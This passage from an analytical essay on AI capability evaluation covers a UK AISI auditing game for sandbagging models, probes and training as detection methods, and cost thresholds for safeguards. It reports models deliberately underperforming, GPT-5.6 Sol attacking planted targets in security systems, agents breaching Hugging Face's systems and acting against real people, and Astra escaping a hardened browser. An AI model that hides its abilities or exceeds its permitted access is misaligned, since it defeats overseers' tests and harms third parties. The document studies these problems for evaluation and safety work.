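This advice is hard to reconcile with another passage in their survey. They list "verifying the absence of a capability" among the tasks that most need mechanistic analysis, because "behavioural tests can only confirm presence". That understates behavioural tests, since repeated failure despite serious attempts to elicit a capability makes it less likely that the model has it. They also assign interpretability the task that they say it is currently worst equipped to do. A complete description of a model's mechanisms could prove that an ability was missing, but no one has such a description of a commercial model.

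The computing required is a further obstacle. Training transcoders for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and the largest models have many times more parameters. In addition, most methods for finding circuits explain how a model chose a single token, but an agent that spends a day repairing software produces a very large number of tokens, and whether it succeeds depends on how they fit together.

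### Using internals to improve a test

Even with only a partial understanding of a model's internals, an evaluator can better choose what to test. Lee and colleagues suggest examining how a model processes ordinary inputs to predict which other inputs will cause trouble, then building a harder test from those inputs. The sums that might come out wrong by exactly ten are a small example of such inputs. The evaluator doesn't have to trust the explanation, because the new test will show whether the prediction was right.

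In 2025, Anthropic identified activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising an artificial test, suppressed them and repeated some of its tests for harmful behaviour. The model behaved worse in some of them. An evaluator could also repeat a capability test in this way. A higher score would suggest that the model had been holding back, but an unchanged score would be harder to interpret, because the evaluator might have suppressed the wrong activations.

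### A contest to find sandbagging

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which directly compares evidence from outputs, activations and further training. A red team prepared three honest models and two that deliberately underperformed on some tests. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. For comparison, it also had a weaker model that it knew to be honest.

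In the first phase, the blue team had 160 working hours. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accusing all three honest models of sandbagging.

The main reason was that it relied too heavily on outputs. The sandbaggers' wrong answers looked like the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model, and prompts inviting them to admit to sandbagging didn't work reliably. The honest models had harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, that made them look suspicious.

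The blue team did better with probes trained on other data to detect deception, which correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many of the tests. But double negatives also triggered the probes in honest models. The team struggled to choose a threshold for a warning, and didn't know how far to trust the probes when they disagreed with the transcripts. Sparse autoencoders and probes made specifically for sandbagging later showed some promise, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging.

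In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, which helped the team identify the one it had missed. But some honest models also improved, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

These totals are weak evidence of the team's skill. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, and someone who called every model honest would get three right. Taylor and colleagues warn that they can't estimate detection rates from so few models and a single blue team. The more informative finding is that one method always removed the underperformance, even though no method reliably showed which models had been underperforming.

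For an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, removing sandbagging may be enough. Training on one worked answer is very unlikely to teach a model a difficult skill, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the skill. The honest models' improvement was a false alarm about sandbagging, but it also suggested that their original scores were too low. For both sandbagging and honest models, the score after training is the better estimate of capability.

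An evaluator can train a model on a correct answer and then test it without understanding the model's internals. Training changes the weights, but the evidence is still a test score. The method needs a question that closely resembles those in the test, along with its correct answer. Training on a different test sometimes worked, but it could fail on models that underperformed only on selected tests. For open-ended work, such as running a research project, it may be hard to say what a perfect demonstration would look like.

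Whether a model was sandbagging still matters for another reason. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the study, notes that a model that hides its abilities may be deceptive in other ways. It adds that probes and training both require more access than developers often give outside testers, who may have only the model's outputs.

The red team had planted the underperformance, and Taylor and colleagues think it may have been easier to remove than sandbagging that a model chose for its own reasons. Such a model might resist the training. But it might also be easier to catch, because it would probably have to reason about when to fail, and might do so in a chain of thought that evaluators could read.

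## Deciding when the two kinds of evidence disagree

Developers usually have to decide how to release a model before anyone has established what it can do. Besides estimating how likely the model is to have a capability, they need to weigh the consequences of missing a capability it has against those of assuming one it lacks, because one mistake may be much worse than the other.

### How probable a capability has to be

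Let $C$ be the cost of wrongly treating a model as capable, and $L$ the cost of wrongly treating it as incapable. (In the odds formula, $C$ stood for the capability itself.) If the model is capable with probability $p$, treating it as capable has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$, and treating it as incapable has an expected cost of $pL$. Treating it as capable is therefore cheaper when $pL > (1-p)C$, which rearranges to

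$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

Suppose the capability is breaking into well-defended company networks. Unnecessary safeguards would cost £1 million, and releasing a capable model without them would cause £99 million of damage. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, so the developer should add the safeguards even if it thinks the model is probably incapable.

Now suppose a company is considering replacing the specialists who look for holes in its network with the same model. Treating the model as capable when it isn't would be the more expensive mistake, because the company would lose its specialists and leave the holes open. If that costs 19 times as much as paying specialists it doesn't need, the threshold is 19/(19 + 1), or 95%. An evaluator who puts the probability that the model is capable at 30% should advise the developer to add safeguards and the company to keep its specialists.

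The company also needs a more reliable model than an attacker does. An attacker may be content with one success in a hundred attempts, but a model that finds one hole in a hundred can't replace a specialist.

With a threshold of 1%, an evaluator who starts at 10% should recommend safeguards before running any tests. The tests are still useful because they might justify removing the safeguards. In the earlier example, failing one careful test lowered the probability from 50% to about 9%. A second independent failure of the same strength would lower it to about 1%, and a third to 0.1%, but independent failures are hard to get. Another test is worth waiting for only if some possible result would change the decision and the delay would do less harm than the mistakes it is likely to prevent.

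### A success that should be impossible

Sometimes a model passes a test that a mechanistic argument implies it can't. The behavioural evidence should usually prevail, because a false premise in the argument is more likely than a run of lucky passes on a well-designed test. Suppose the argument had convinced the evaluator that the model had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being capable. Using the earlier figures for fresh questions, one pass would raise that chance to 8%, and a second independent pass would raise it to 89%. One pass is enough to justify the safeguards, but the company that wants to replace its specialists would need more than two.

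Before changing their mind, the evaluator should check that the argument's assumptions fit the tested system, then repeat the test with new questions.

The main exception is an argument about what information the model could have had. Suppose a model correctly reports 20 coin tosses recorded in a file that it supposedly can't open. It would guess them all about once in a million attempts, so luck is a poor explanation, but the evaluator should conclude that the model got into the file, not that it can predict coin tosses. The evaluator should then toss the coin again and keep the results off the computer. The original success is still good evidence that the model can get into files.

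### A success that may come from a shortcut

Conflicts of this kind are more common. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one from the company's assessment of GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. All 20 became public between June and August 2026.

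Astra scored 39% on the new version, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. The drop doesn't show how much contamination had inflated the first score, because the new flaws may also have been harder to exploit. Astra still did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported, so it can't have remembered them from its training data.

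Astra's 39% success rate in exploiting recent, serious flaws is more than enough evidence for a developer deciding on safeguards. But a company that wanted to know which newly announced flaws attackers could exploit couldn't rely on Astra's results, because it failed to exploit most of them.

When a model passes a test but is suspected of using a shortcut, the evaluator should accept the result for tasks like those in the test and be cautious about extending it to others. The evaluator should first run a test where the shortcut and the real ability would give different answers, as McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did with sentences about doctors and actors. If the model fails that test, nobody should rely on it for unfamiliar cases. The developer may still need safeguards, because a model that has only memorised a working attack can give it to someone who wants to use it.

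An agent can also take a shortcut during the test. After agents taking a cyber test broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. With the models' usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went for those targets in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. An evaluator should therefore read the logs before crediting a model like GPT-5.6 Sol with solving its assigned task.

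### A failure that may hide an ability

A model might fail a test while a probe suggests that it is sandbagging, or while its activations seem to encode the right answers. A sandbagging model would fail whether or not it had the capability, so its failure is almost no evidence either way (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), and the evaluator should return to their pre-test estimate of the probability that the model has the capability. If the threshold for keeping safeguards is a 1% probability, this usually means keeping them.

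For this decision, the mechanistic evidence should therefore prevail, but only provisionally and only if it was measured on the model in question. The evaluator also needs to know how often the probe raises false alarms. In the sandbagging game run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the probes also flagged honest models with odd habits.

The evaluator should first train the model on one or two correct answers and test it again, which restored the hidden performance in that game. If the score stays low after this and other serious attempts to elicit the ability, the evaluator should go back to treating the failures as evidence that the model can't do the task.

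The company that wants to replace its specialists can ignore the probe. If nobody can get the model to do the work, it doesn't matter to the company whether the ability is hidden or missing.

### A failure that both kinds of evidence predict

A model may also fail at a task that a mechanistic argument had already implied it couldn't do. The two kinds of evidence then agree, and an evaluator can be most confident that the capability is missing when the argument came first and the tests were thorough. But an evaluator who expects failure may stop testing after one bad prompt. An explanation devised after the failure adds much less support, and it may be wrong, as OpenAI's was for GPT-3's poor results on word meanings.

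The best test here is to remove the supposed obstacle. With the shuffled cups, for instance, the evaluator can let the model write down each row. If the model still fails, the theory did not fully explain the failure. Users can remove the obstacle too, so an evaluator assessing a dangerous capability should judge the model with the obstacle removed.

### Arguing that a model can't do something

In aviation and nuclear power, companies present regulators with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted this idea to AI. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the model could cause one but can be trusted not to. For much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to the judgement of credible AI advisers.

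The first of these is an *inability argument*, and it requires more than a list of failed tests. Later in 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for making one about cyberattacks. The developer first describes how the model could cause serious harm, then derives test tasks from those descriptions, then specifies the conditions of testing, and only then presents the results. For the results to support the conclusion, several other things have to be true:

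- The developer has thought of all the important ways the model could cause harm.
- A model that could cause the harm would also pass the tests.
- The evaluators brought out at least as much of the model's ability as an attacker could.
- The model was not sandbagging.

Suppose the developer is 90% sure of each, independently of the others. The chance that all four are true is

$$0.9^4 \approx 66\%.$$

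If the model would be dangerous in one in ten of the remaining cases, the chance that it is dangerous is 3.4%, still above the 1% threshold. To get below 1%, the developer has to strengthen the argument as well as add more tests.

A single failure can be weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network that came before them. Its performance on AISI's simulated networks was also still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI then tested a newer version of the model, which completed Cooling Tower. That version was stronger, so its success doesn't prove that the first one could have done it, but anyone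 who had used the first result to argue that the model lacked the ability would soon have been out of date.

Mechanistic evidence could help with some of these requirements. For example, if a developer had kept virology out of the training data, the model's failures on virology tests could plausibly be due to a lack of knowledge rather than sandbagging or poor prompts. This explanation would be much less reassuring if the model could look up virology on the web.

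### Anthropic's decisions about biology

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, with stronger protection against theft of the weights and with filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It added these safeguards because it had decided that it could no longer make an inability argument. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any earlier model was dangerous enough to need them. It couldn't do so for Claude Opus 4, though it hadn't established that the model was that dangerous.

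In one of Anthropic's trials, people who used Claude Opus 4 to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. A written plan is weaker evidence than laboratory work, and a later laboratory trial with novices found no significant benefit from models from about the same time. But the later result left a chance well above 1% that the models had doubled people's odds of success, so it would not by itself have justified removing the safeguards.

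In November 2026 Anthropic had to make a similar judgement about a higher threshold, for novel chemical or biological weapons, and decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Anthropic already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, for weapons that aren't novel.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests like these would catch a step change in advance. The two views are compatible, because tests can show that one model lacks a capability without giving any warning that the next will have it. A developer can partly allow for this by acting at a lower score than the one it considers dangerous, but that works only if scores rise before models become dangerous.

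### Breaking into Zero Energy

Tests of cyberattacks in 2026 give some support to Mowshowitz's doubt. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had already beaten it (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI's chief executive said they had expected it to hold for much longer (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

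Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for its offices, system administrators and researchers. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords. They had to take control of the research section by obtaining the stored, scrambled form of its administrator's password. AISI gave them only this goal.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
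|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find, so the models can't have memorised an official solution. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks.

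The results are also good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on Zero Energy. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed in 12 runs in a row only about 5% of the time, so Astra's true success rate there is probably higher. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed on others.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that made the task easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system was watching for an attack. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they didn't have to break into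 the outer machines first.

Other conditions may have made the task harder than a real attack. The network was small, with no real users to deceive and no neglected old systems to exploit. AISI also thinks the models could have done better with improved software around them, larger budgets or a human guide.

### Is the "Critical" rating right?

OpenAI's scale for dangerous capabilities includes a "Critical" level for cyberattacks, described in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a goal.

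On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, and began taking precautions such as isolating the model during tests and pausing some internal work with it. On 1 September, after more testing, it concluded that Astra did reach the level. Its experts had watched the model break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. So OpenAI took precautions on weaker evidence than it required to assign the rating, and all the evidence it described was behavioural.

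Constantin reports that AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the rating of both Astra models. The results mostly concern the second condition, since the models were given only a goal and devised their own attack on a hardened network. The results don't fully meet that condition, because the router mistake let the models skip the first stage and the network had no active defenders.

Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but never successfully attacked a fully hardened one. The model scored 52% on evasion, almost no improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Zero Energy had no one for the model to evade, so AISI's result doesn't show whether it would succeed against a company that was watching.

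Irregular's other results show why a hard test was necessary. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. Those scores alone would suggest that the two models were nearly equal, even though one always succeeded on Zero Energy and the other never did.

The remaining doubts hardly matter for a decision about safeguards, because the probability that the Astra models could do serious damage is far above any reasonable threshold. A company that wanted to rely on one of them to test its defences would need to know more, especially how the model performs on networks like its own.

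### Whether precautions can ever end

An obvious objection to acting on low probabilities is that a developer that adds safeguards because it can't rule out a capability may never be able to remove them, since no number of failed tests can prove that a model lacks the capability. It is also easy to imagine further dangers that nobody has ruled out.

Caution also has drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and warned that these would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. More testing can also cause harm and delay. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests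 while it tightened security, and could resume most of its testing only around the end of September.

The threshold rule partly answers this objection because it doesn't require proof. A developer can remove safeguards when the probability falls below $C/(C+L)$. Anthropic showed that developers can make such a judgement when it released Claude Sonnet 4 without the stronger safeguards it applied to the more capable Claude Opus 4, released the same day, because it judged that Sonnet 4 didn't need them. It also described its decision about Opus 4 as provisional. Developers could go further and announce in advance which results would lead them to remove a safeguard.

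Safeguards also differ in cost. If $L$ is 99 million pounds, a filter that costs one million is worth adding when the probability is above 1%, but withholding the whole model at a cost of 20 million is worthwhile only above about 17%. Weak evidence can therefore justify a cheap safeguard without justifying an expensive one. These thresholds assume that each safeguard prevents all the damage. If the filter prevented only half of it, its threshold would be about 2%.

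The objection is strongest against $L$, because nobody has good data on how much damage a model might do. If $L$ were 9 times $C$ instead of 99 times, the threshold would be 10%, and the single careful test in the earlier example, which left a 9% chance, would have been enough to justify removing the safeguards. Two people can therefore agree about what a test shows and still disagree about the safeguards because they estimate the damage differently. Someone could also justify any precaution by making $L$ large enough, so developers should publish their estimates and explain them.

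Whoever chooses the threshold may not bear all the harm from setting it too high or too low. A developer loses revenue if it adds unnecessary safeguards, but most of the damage from a cyberattack would fall on other people. A developer that considered only its own losses would therefore set the threshold too high. Safeguards also burden other people, including security teams who can't use the model to find holes before attackers do. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, then extend access to more defenders.
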